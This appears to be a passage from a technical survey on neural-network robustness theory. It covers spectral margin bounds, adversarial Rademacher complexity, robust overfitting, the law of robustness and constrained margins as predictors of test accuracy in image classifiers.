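The numerator converges to a constant $C$ that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. The distance therefore approaches 1 with a gap of order $1/\ln t$, unless the initial weights make $C$ zero.

Under the update rules with learning rate $\eta$, the difference $w_1-w_2$ is about $\ln(\eta t)$ late in training, so for $C=1$ the gap is about $1/\ln(\eta t)$.

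| $\eta t$ | Gap to the best distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.145 | 0.855 |
| $10^6$ | 0.072 | 0.928 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.036 | 0.964 |

Halving the gap requires squaring the training time. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and report simulations with common initial weights in which convergence was often slower still. They argue that larger networks are very unlikely to do better, since they can contain this small one. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. In this example the slowness matters little, because the network has most of its distance early and is slow only in gaining the last few percent. It matters more where the initial weights leave the boundary close to one of the points.

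The same logarithm may help explain Lyu and Li's experiment, in which a growing learning rate made the normalized margin increase faster. For linear classifiers, other researchers have proved much faster convergence when the step size increases as the loss falls. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could overshoot in a ReLU network and switch units off permanently.

### How far two-layer theory reaches

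The theorems on fragile solutions cover two-layer ReLU networks, two classes, $L_2$ distance and data made of nearly orthogonal points or clusters. Lyu and Li's theorem applies to deeper homogeneous networks, but it only identifies the optimization problem that training approaches. It doesn't establish whether the solutions have short distances to the decision boundary. Extending the cluster results to many layers would require a new argument.

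In the averaging classifier, the distance divided by the length of the input is $1/\sqrt k$, so a measured ratio can still be converted into a rough number of clusters, $k$. DeepFool's average ratios for ordinary networks correspond to about 25 to 83 clusters for handwritten digits, 1,100 to 1,900 for CIFAR-10 and 137,000 to 277,000 for ImageNet.

The figure for digits is believable, since people write each digit in several styles. For CIFAR-10, it exceeds the 1,024 orthogonal points that Vardi and colleagues' theorem allows in 3,072 dimensions. For ImageNet, it approaches or exceeds GoogLeNet's 150,528 input dimensions, and a space cannot have more orthogonal directions than dimensions. Real images are neither orthogonal nor all of one length, so the comparison can be off by a large factor. Even so, averaging over clusters seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall on photographs. Part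 of it must come from effects that a two-layer model of separate clusters leaves out, such as the gradient growing steeper between an image and the boundary.

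## What generalization bounds based on output margins say about robustness

The theorems on clustered data show that a network can be accurate on new inputs that lie very close to its decision boundary. The logit margin is nevertheless central to the theory of accuracy on new inputs. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a classifier's test error, computed from its weights and training data, and many bounds for neural networks use the logit margins of the training examples. Such a bound supports a conclusion about robustness only if it also covers inputs that someone has changed.

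### The spectral margin bound

One of the best-known bounds comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Suppose the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs, and choose any margin threshold $\gamma>0$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,C\,\ln W}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

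The left side is the clean test error. The first term on the right, $\hat R_\gamma$, is the share of training examples whose logit margin is $\gamma$ or less, which includes the misclassified examples and those classified correctly by only a small margin. In the second term, $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, $W$ is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input as a layer, and $C$ measures the size of the weights. The last term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

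In its simplest form, the weight measure is

$$C=(s_1 s_2\cdots s_l)\,\bigl(r_1^{2/3}+r_2^{2/3}+\dots+r_l^{2/3}\bigr)^{3/2},\qquad r_i=b_i/s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and $b_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. The product of the spectral norms is the layer-by-layer upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second factor is a correction of at least $l^{3/2}$ for $l$ layers.

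Dividing by the weights is necessary because multiplying the last layer by 10 allows a $\gamma$ ten times larger without changing $\hat R_\gamma$. Without $C$, the second term would then be ten times smaller, even though the classifier makes the same decisions. $C$ also grows tenfold, so including it keeps the term the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this rescaling as the reason a bound on unnormalized margins is not valid.

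Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network trained on random labels can't generalize, yet the raw logit margins of the two networks looked alike. After division by the weight measure and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalized margins were also much larger on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, a harder task. So the normalized margin is informative about clean test error, at least for comparing tasks.

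### Why the bound covers only clean error

The bound involves no perturbed inputs and no perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The left side is the probability of an error on an unperturbed test input, and $\hat R_\gamma$ is computed on unperturbed training inputs. The remaining terms depend on the lengths of the training inputs, the weights and the number of examples.

The proof uses the spectral norms to limit the effect of changing the weights while the inputs stay fixed. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list, which slightly changes that layer's output, and the later layers magnify this change by at most the product of their spectral norms. Small norms therefore mean that a short list of networks can approximate every network in the class on the training inputs. The class then has less capacity to fit the training labels by chance, so training error is a better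 guide to test error. The same norms also limit how much a change in the input can grow on its way to the logits, but the proof doesn't involve such changes.

Bartlett and colleagues drew a connection to adversarial examples, describing the margin as "nothing more than the distance an input must traverse before its label is flipped". This is true for a linear two-class model if the margin is divided by the norm of the weights, but not for the logit margin of a deep network. As evidence, they added uniform random noise at a scale of 0.15 to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the label in 5.86% of cases for the 100 images with the smallest margins, and in 0.04% of cases for images with large margins. This is evidence that margins rank a single network's images by robustness to some degree, but random noise is a poor test of the distance to the boundary.

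### A vanishing bound with a distance of 0.01

A classifier with two inputs shows that the bound can be small while the distance is short. Let the score be

$$f(x_1,z)=x_1+c\,z$$

with a positive score meaning the first class. In the data, $x_1$ is $+1$ for the first class and $-1$ for the second, and $z$ is always 0. Every logit margin is then 1 and the test error is 0, whatever the value of $c$. Training can't correct $c$ either, because the data never use the second input.

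The gradient of the score is $(1,c)$, so every input is at $L_2$ distance $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ from the boundary. At $c=100$, lowering $z$ from 0 to $-0.01$ reduces the score of an input in the first class from 1 to 0. For this one-layer classifier $C=\sqrt{1+c^2}$, and all inputs have length 1, so with $\gamma$ just below 1 the second term of the bound is about $\sqrt{1+c^2}/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

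| $c$ | Logit margin | Clean test error | $L_2$ distance | Second term, $n=10^6$ | Second term, $n=10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A larger $c$ makes the bound worse, but more data offsets this. With ten billion examples, the bound guarantees a clean error of roughly 0.1% for the classifier with $c=100$. But more data from this distribution doesn't increase the distance to the decision boundary, so the classifier's robust error at a radius of 0.02 is still 100%.

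### The distance that a normalized margin guarantees

There is a good reply to this example. In the last row, the logit margin divided by the norm of the weights is 1/100, which is exactly the distance. The raw margin hid the problem, and the normalized margin revealed it. This works in deep networks too, because the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. From the inequality that Tsuzuku and colleagues used,

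$$d_2(x)\ \ge\ \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,\prod_i s_i}$$

So a normalized margin guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary, and this guarantee does not rely on the generalization bound. Its usefulness depends on how large that distance is. The table gives the distance for a network with ten layers and a logit margin of 10.

| Spectral norm of each layer | Product over ten layers | Guaranteed $L_2$ distance |
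|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1.3 | 13.8 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 57.7 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 0.00012 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store is one step in one colour of one pixel, which has an $L_2$ length of 0.0039. The guaranteed distance for layers of norm 3 is about one thirtieth of that, so no other 8-bit image lies within it.

Measured distances are far longer. Pintor and colleagues found median $L_2$ distances of 1.41 for an ordinary network on handwritten digits and 0.61 for a CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, roughly 12,000 and 5,000 times the guaranteed 0.00012. Their networks didn't have ten layers of norm 3, so these ratios only roughly indicate how loose the guarantee is. On one real network, an attack by Tsuzuku and colleagues succeeded at about eighty times the guaranteed distance. Attacks give upper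 estimates of the distance to the boundary, so the true gaps may be smaller.

The normalized margin can also rank networks in the wrong order. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) by a low percentile of the training margins. The result was consistently larger for adversarial training than for ordinary training, so the adversarially trained networks had smaller normalized margins. Yet these networks have longer distances to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, an attack within 8/255 in $L_\infty$ fooled the ordinary VGG-19 on every test image and the adversarially trained one on 58.92%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Xiao and colleagues measured the adversarially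 trained networks' margins on attacked images, where margins are smaller.

The same product of spectral norms that shortens the guaranteed distance also inflates the generalization bound. For ten layers of norm 3, the weight measure $C$ is at least $59{,}049\times10^{3/2}$, or about 1.9 million. With inputs of length 1 and $\gamma=10$, the second term falls below 1 only after about 35 billion training examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Until then the bound is trivial, because no error rate exceeds 100%. A more careful proof would not remove the product if it covered all networks with a given product of spectral norms, because Bartlett and colleagues showed that the capacity of this class to fit random labels grows in proportion to the product.

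### Bounds on the robust error

To draw conclusions about robustness from training data, a bound must have the robust error on its left side. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state the basic form. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{robust error}(\epsilon)\ \le\ \hat R^{\text{adv}}_\gamma+2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{adv}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

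Here $\hat R^{\text{adv}}_\gamma$ is the share of training inputs for which some change of size up to $\epsilon$ reduces the logit margin to $\gamma$ or less. In the two-input example with $c=100$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ in $L_2$, the attack lowers every margin from 1 to about $-1$, so this share is 100% and the bound does not wrongly imply that the network is robust.

The quantity $\mathfrak R^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Ordinary Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the training inputs. A class that matches random signs well can fit the training set by chance, so its training error is a poor guide to its test error. The adversarial version uses each function's worst-case loss within $\epsilon$ of an input instead of its loss at the input.

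The worst-case $L_\infty$ attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Yin and colleagues proved that, for weight vectors with $L_2$ norm at most $\Omega$, the attack adds at most $\epsilon\,\Omega\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity, where $d$ is the input dimension. They also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times this amount, so the dependence on dimension is unavoidable under this constraint. Limiting the $L_1$ norm of the weights instead removes the dependence.

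Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, concluded more reassuringly that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization. Their extra term is $\epsilon M/\sqrt n$, where $M$ bounds the dual norm of the weights, and it has no explicit $\sqrt d$. The results agree because a vector with an $L_2$ norm of 1 can have an $L_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$, and Khim and Loh include this possible growth in $M$, while Yin and colleagues show it as a separate factor.

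The extra complexity often matters much less than the loss of margin. For photographs with pixel values around 0.5 and an attack of 8/255, the extra complexity is only about 6% of the ordinary complexity, because the norm of the change is about 6% of the norm of the photograph. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.2, the same attack lowers the score gap by 19.3, so an input with a margin of 10 is misclassified.

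Deep networks are harder, since nobody has a formula for the worst change to the input. Khim and Loh instead gave the attacker more power than a real one has, letting the change to the input differ from one path through the network to another. A bound on this attacker's success also bounds a real attacker's, but it can be very loose and still contains the product of layer norms. Yin and colleagues used a similar kind of upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that, for deep networks limited only by the product of spectral norms, the adversarial complexity under $L_\infty$ attacks grows at least as fast as $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ times that product.

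Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Earlier proofs worked through a network layer by layer with fixed training inputs, but the worst change to an input depends on all the layers at once. Their solution compares two networks at a single point. For any two networks and any training input, some point within $\epsilon$ of the input exists at which the networks' losses differ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. If two networks have similar weights, their losses are similar at that point, and so their worst-case losses are similar too. For attacks in $L_2$, a network with $l$ layers, at most $h$ units per layer and Frobenius norms $M_i$ then has a complexity of order

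$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\ln l}\;\prod_i M_i}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

where $B$ is now the length of the longest input.

### A margin over all layers

The product of norms appears because the logit margin measures a change only at the end of the network. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replaced it with the all-layer margin. Suppose an attacker can add a change $\delta_i$ to the output of every layer at once, scaled by the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin $m_{\text{all}}(x)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}$ that leads to a wrong answer. For networks that make no training errors, Wei and Ma proved that

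$$\text{clean test error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{1}{m_{\text{all}}(x_j)^2}}$$

up to logarithms and a small remainder, where $C_i$ measures the size of layer $i$. The layer sizes are now added instead of multiplied. The effect of depth moves into the all-layer margin, which depends on how strongly the network amplifies changes near each training input, not on the worst case over all possible inputs.

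The definition also implies a relation to the input distance that the logit margin lacks. Any change to the input that causes an error also changes the output of the first layer, and an attacker on the layers could make that change directly. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant $s_1$, then

$$d_2(x)\ \ge\ \frac{\|x\|_2\,m_{\text{all}}(x)}{s_1}$$

Only one layer's norm is left in the denominator. The difficulty is now in computing $m_{\text{all}}$, a minimum over changes to every layer that is at least as hard to find as the input distance. An attack on the layers gives an upper estimate of it, which doesn't guarantee any distance.

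Wei and Ma also bound robust error, using the worst values of the same quantities within $\epsilon$ of each training input, and this bound again avoids an explicit exponential dependence on depth. Yin and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply to it because that lower bound concerns only the output margin. Wei and Ma also trained WideResNets to have a larger all-layer margin and reported better clean and robust accuracy than strong baselines.

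### Robust overfitting

All the robust bounds limit the gap between training and test performance. In practice this gap is large, as Xiao and colleagues found for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of size up to 8/255.

| Training | Error measured | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% |
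| Adversarial | Robust | 0.02% | 58.92% |

The ordinary network has a robust gap of zero because the attack succeeds on every training and test image. A small gap is therefore only useful if the robust training error is also small. The adversarially trained network has almost no robust training error, but it fails on more than half of the test images under attack. Judging by the attack, its boundary is more than 8/255 away from nearly every training image, but not from most test images. In ordinary training, by contrast, Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images in distance to the boundary.

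Xiao and colleagues connect the large robust gap to the $\epsilon$ in their bound. But with pixel values up to 1, raising $\epsilon$ from zero to 8/255 increases their $L_\infty$ bound by only 3% at the same margin threshold, while the measured gap more than doubles, from 26.34 to 58.90 points. Smaller margins under attack could account for some of the increase in the gap, but the bound's explicit dependence on $\epsilon$ explains very little of it.

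The gap also grows during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), the network's robust test error, measured with a ten-step gradient attack at 8/255, was 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, but 51.4% by the end of training. After a certain point, further training kept lowering the robust loss on the training images while raising it on the test images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and contrast it with ordinary deep learning, where training to zero error usually does little harm. Late in training, the margin on attacked training images can therefore improve while new images get closer to the decision boundary. The simplest remedy is to stop training early, using the robust error on held-out images to choose when.

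### More data for robustness than for accuracy

Part of the gap may come from a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs are Gaussian clouds centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so it can be much larger than the signal. The paper shows that one training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, using that example multiplied by its label as the classifier's weight vector $w$.

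An example with $d=3{,}072$ shows why the same classifier is fragile. Every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the noise has standard deviation 4, and the attacker can move every coordinate of the input by up to 0.5. The clean margin averages about 1 per coordinate, because the noise in $w$ and the noise in the new input mostly cancel in the sum. The attack lowers the margin by $0.5\|w\|_1$, and the noise in $w$ doesn't cancel in $\|w\|_1$ because it is a sum of absolute values. With one training example, $\|w\|_1$ is about 3.3 per coordinate, so the attack lowers the margin by about 1.65 per coordinate and most margins become negative. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in $w$ and brings $\|w\|_1$ back towards 1 per coordinate.

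| Training examples | Attack's effect per coordinate | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.01 | Below 0.001% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.65 | Below 0.001% | 0.2% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this averaging method needs a number of examples of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ once $\epsilon$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$. They also proved that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of order $\log d$. Any classifier learned from fewer examples than this lower bound has robust error close to one half or worse. For such data, some sample sizes allow tiny clean error but make low robust error impossible, so a correct bound on clean error can't also serve as a bound on robust error.

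The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, as a model of handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before classifying undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1, and so removes the need for extra data. This fits the results networks had reached by 2018, when the best robust accuracy was about 90% on digits but 47% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was about 87%.

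Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 might be too small for standard networks to do much better than 47% robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 67.7%, which is still consistent with data being the limit, because later networks improved partly through extra training data. Xiao and colleagues found that improved methods still had a gap of about 20 points between training and testing, with robust accuracy of around 80% and 60% respectively.

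### The law of robustness

The number of parameters may limit robustness as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant $L$ is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are typically enough to fit $n$ labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt d$. Reducing it to order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images of 3,072 inputs each. A network with 10 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4, up to constant factors.

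The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and some other high-dimensional distributions. It implies that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match the label noise, and Bubeck and Sellke bound the probability by about $e^{-a\,nd/L^2}$ for a small constant $a$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

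The law of robustness sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so it can show that a small network is steep somewhere but not that a large one is smooth. In the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, for example, extra width didn't lengthen the distances to the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant is also the largest slope anywhere, which may be far from the data, so a large constant makes short distances possible but doesn't prove that they occur.

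Several papers have since relaxed the law's assumptions, which include noisy labels and isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to more general data. According to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower limit for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region includes a case of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $50{,}000^{1/3072}$ is 1.004, so the law implies almost nothing without some assumption about the data. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, covers functions with several outputs, as classifiers have. With $K$ outputs, the Euclidean version of the limit is weaker by a factor of at most $\sqrt K$, or about 3.2 for ten classes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the argument from fitting numbers to classification and concludes that stable classifiers also need many more parameters than fitting alone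 requires.

The general law also restricts the size of the weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that a two-layer network of width $m$ that fits random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights are. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies this case. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so the conjectured bound matches the general law.

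### The size of the robust bounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent robust bounds are tighter in form than those of 2018, but they still contain the product of norms. *S2O* (2026), a paper on improving adversarial training, adopts a bound that Xiao, Sun and Luo published in 2023. Apart from constants and a small confidence term, the gap between the robust margin loss in training and the robust test error is at most

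$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,l}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{h\ln(lh)}{n}\ \prod_i s_i^2\ \sum_i\frac{M_i^2}{s_i^2}}$$

for $l$ layers of $h$ units. For the ten-layer network with norms of 3, the second sum is at least 10. Taking $h=1{,}000$, $\gamma=10$, inputs of length 1 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the expression comes to at least 80,000, for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues calculated their own bound for real VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and got values above $10^9$. In the 2026 version of their paper, they still describe tighter norm-based bounds as an open problem, for clean error as well as robust error.

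*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds below 100% on the ordinary test error of trained networks, without modifying the networks. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds on robust error in 2024, but for stochastic neural networks, whose weights are random at each prediction. Those bounds don't transfer to the fixed networks whose distances to the decision boundary researchers usually measure. Bounds that rely on products of layer norms have not produced a useful number for fixed deep networks.

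Separate test images are a more practical source of guarantees. Suppose a verifier proves that 60% of 10,000 fresh images are correctly classified and more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. Hoeffding's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that robust accuracy on the whole distribution is at least 58.8%. This calculation doesn't use margins or weight norms, but it requires a certificate for each image counted as robust, and verifiers can rarely produce these for ordinary networks of practical size.

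## Whether input distance predicts test accuracy

In trained networks, the distance from the training images to the decision boundary mostly doesn't predict accuracy on new images. The link appears only when the distance is measured along the directions in which the data vary. There is a proof that supports expecting fewer errors at larger distances, which leave more room for new images to differ from the training images.

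### A bound based on input distance

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, by Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, contains a proof that links input distance to test accuracy. Suppose a network classifies every training input correctly and each one is more than $r$ from the boundary. We can divide the input space into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within $r$ of each other, then split each cell by class. If a test input shares a cell with a training input, the two have the same label and the network gives them the same class, so it classifies the test input correctly. Errors can occur only in cells without a training example, and test inputs fall in those cells less often as the number of training examples grows relative to the number of cells.

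The number of cells depends on the dimension $k$ of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. This can be far smaller than the number of pixels. If the inputs fill a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, or manifold, whose size and shape a constant $C$ describes, then with $K$ classes and $n$ examples the gap between training and test error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

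$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\;K\,(2C/r)^k}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The depth and width of the network don't appear in this bound, but $k$ is an exponent, so halving the distance multiplies the number of examples needed by $2^k$. For ten classes, the table gives the number of examples at which the first term falls to 1 and the bound begins to be informative.

| Data dimension $k$ | Examples needed, $r=C/2$ | Examples needed, $r=C/4$ |
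|---|---|---|
| 2 | 222 | 887 |
| 5 | 14,200 | 454,000 |
| 10 | 14.5 million | 15 billion |
| 20 | 15 trillion | $1.6\times10^{19}$ |

The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes for data with more than a handful of dimensions. Nor does a short distance imply a high test error. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) nevertheless concludes from results of this kind that larger margins improve both the generalization and the robustness of deep networks. Elsayed and colleagues succeeded in training networks to have larger margins, but Mouton and colleagues point out that test accuracy did not improve significantly.

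The proof compares test inputs only with training inputs, and both lie on the data's surface. A boundary can therefore be close to a training image in a direction off the surface without reducing test accuracy. The argument depends on distance to the boundary along the surface.

### Distances in 550 trained networks

Mouton and colleagues tested whether input distance predicts test accuracy on 550 image classifiers from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a 2020 competition. The networks are divided into eight tasks. Those in a task share a dataset but differ in their training settings and design details, and all of them have almost zero training loss. For each network, they averaged the $L_2$ input distance over 5,000 correctly classified training images, or as many as the dataset allowed. They compared the ranking of networks by distance with the ranking by test accuracy,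 using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

The average correlation was 0.24, so distance picked the more accurate of two networks about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In two tasks the correlation was negative. These distances were first-order estimates, but measuring the nearest boundary more accurately did not improve the predictions. When Mouton and colleagues switched to a version of DeepFool, which gets closer to the actual boundary, the average fell to 0.09. In his doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), Mouton measured the distances again with a revised algorithm and a stricter stopping rule for two tasks, and got 0.19.

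### Constrained margins

Their alternative, the constrained margin, is the distance to the boundary when the input can move only along a few chosen directions. These are the first principal components of the training data, the mutually perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Let the rows of a matrix $P$ be the chosen components, each of length 1. The first-order estimate becomes

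$$d_P(x)\approx\min_{j\neq y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\|P\,\nabla g_j(x)\|_2}$$

where $g_j$ is again the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of class $j$. The only change is in the denominator, which now ignores any part of the gradient outside the chosen directions.

The modified DeepFool uses this estimate in place of the usual one, and each step goes only a quarter of the way to the nearest estimated boundary, here the one with class $l$:

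$$x\leftarrow x-0.25\,\frac{g_l(x)}{\|P\,\nabla g_l(x)\|_2^2}\;P^\top P\,\nabla g_l(x)$$

It then clips pixel values to their valid range. The search ends when the distance changes by less than 0.01, when the gap between the two logits stops shrinking, or after 100 steps.

For example, the two-input classifier from the previous section has score $x_1+100z$, and $z$ is always 0 in the data. The data vary only along $x_1$, so $x_1$ is the only component. The input distance is 0.01 and the constrained margin is 1. The classifier makes no errors on new data, so the constrained margin is the better guide to accuracy here, but it does not indicate how robust the classifier is.

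For each dataset, an automatic rule chose the number of components from the point where the explained variance levels off, which gave between 3 and 8 components. The table lists the rank correlations with test accuracy. The last column uses distances at the first hidden layer, the best of the hidden-layer choices tried.

| Data | Components | Input distance | Constrained margin | First hidden layer |
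|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 8 | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 5 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
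| Average | | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.66 means that the constrained margin ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. Better measurement did help here, since the first-order estimate alone averaged 0.58. On the competition's score, which controls for training settings, constrained margins averaged 27.0 over the four held-out tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry.

On CIFAR-10, the relationship between constrained margin and accuracy differed between networks with two and with six convolutional layers, so comparisons are safest between networks of equal depth. On CINIC-10 without batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values), constrained margin did worse than plain input distance, and no number of components raised the correlation above 0.4. The networks are also small by current standards, with at most about 12 layers.

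### Where the nearest boundary lies

Mouton and colleagues take their explanation from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), which argues that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. For instance, the border pixels of a handwritten digit are always black, so an attack that brightens them produces an image that would never appear in the data.

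To test this, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. They attacked networks trained on these letters and searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle.

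That result is weaker than it sounds, because we would expect near-perpendicular attacks if the network's weak directions had nothing to do with the data. The letters vary in six continuous ways and each image has 784 pixels, so if the manifold is roughly flat near an image, a random change has only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

In a second, more telling experiment, Stutz and colleagues computed on-manifold adversarial examples by altering a letter's position, shear, scale and rotation instead of changing its pixels directly. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared this attack with the ordinary pixel attack. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, while the pixel attack's success rate hardly changed except on adversarially trained networks. They also compared the average length of successful pixel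 changes on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and found the same pattern. Ordinary input distance is a poor predictor of test accuracy because more data made the networks more accurate without noticeably increasing that distance.

Training with on-manifold examples also improved test accuracy, by a lot on the letters but much less on Fashion-MNIST, where the manifold had to be approximated with a generative model. *Manifold attack* (2020) reports gains in both accuracy and robustness from a related method.

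Mouton tested whether the choice of components mattered. Ten randomly chosen components predicted accuracy much less well than the first ten. On CIFAR-10, sets of later components did worse than random sets, and some gave negative correlations. Adding more components to the first ten lowered the correlation towards that of the plain input distance.

The same measurements complicate the manifold explanation. On CINIC-10, the average distance to the boundary dropped quickly after the first few components, and Mouton and colleagues place many of the nearby boundaries between roughly the 100th and the 1,000th component out of 3,072. Photographs vary slightly along these directions, so the always-black border of a digit is a poor model for them. Their boundary seems to be closest along faint patterns that real images contain. Beyond the 1,000th component, DeepFool often had trouble reaching a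 boundary within the legal pixel range, so the distances there are unreliable.

### A case where accuracy costs distance

Some researchers argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve on which the $L_\infty$ length of adversarial changes falls from 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The attacks behind this curve targeted each image's least likely class, so these lengths are far greater than the distance to the nearest boundary. Stutz and colleagues object that the networks differ in design and training, either of which could produce the trend.

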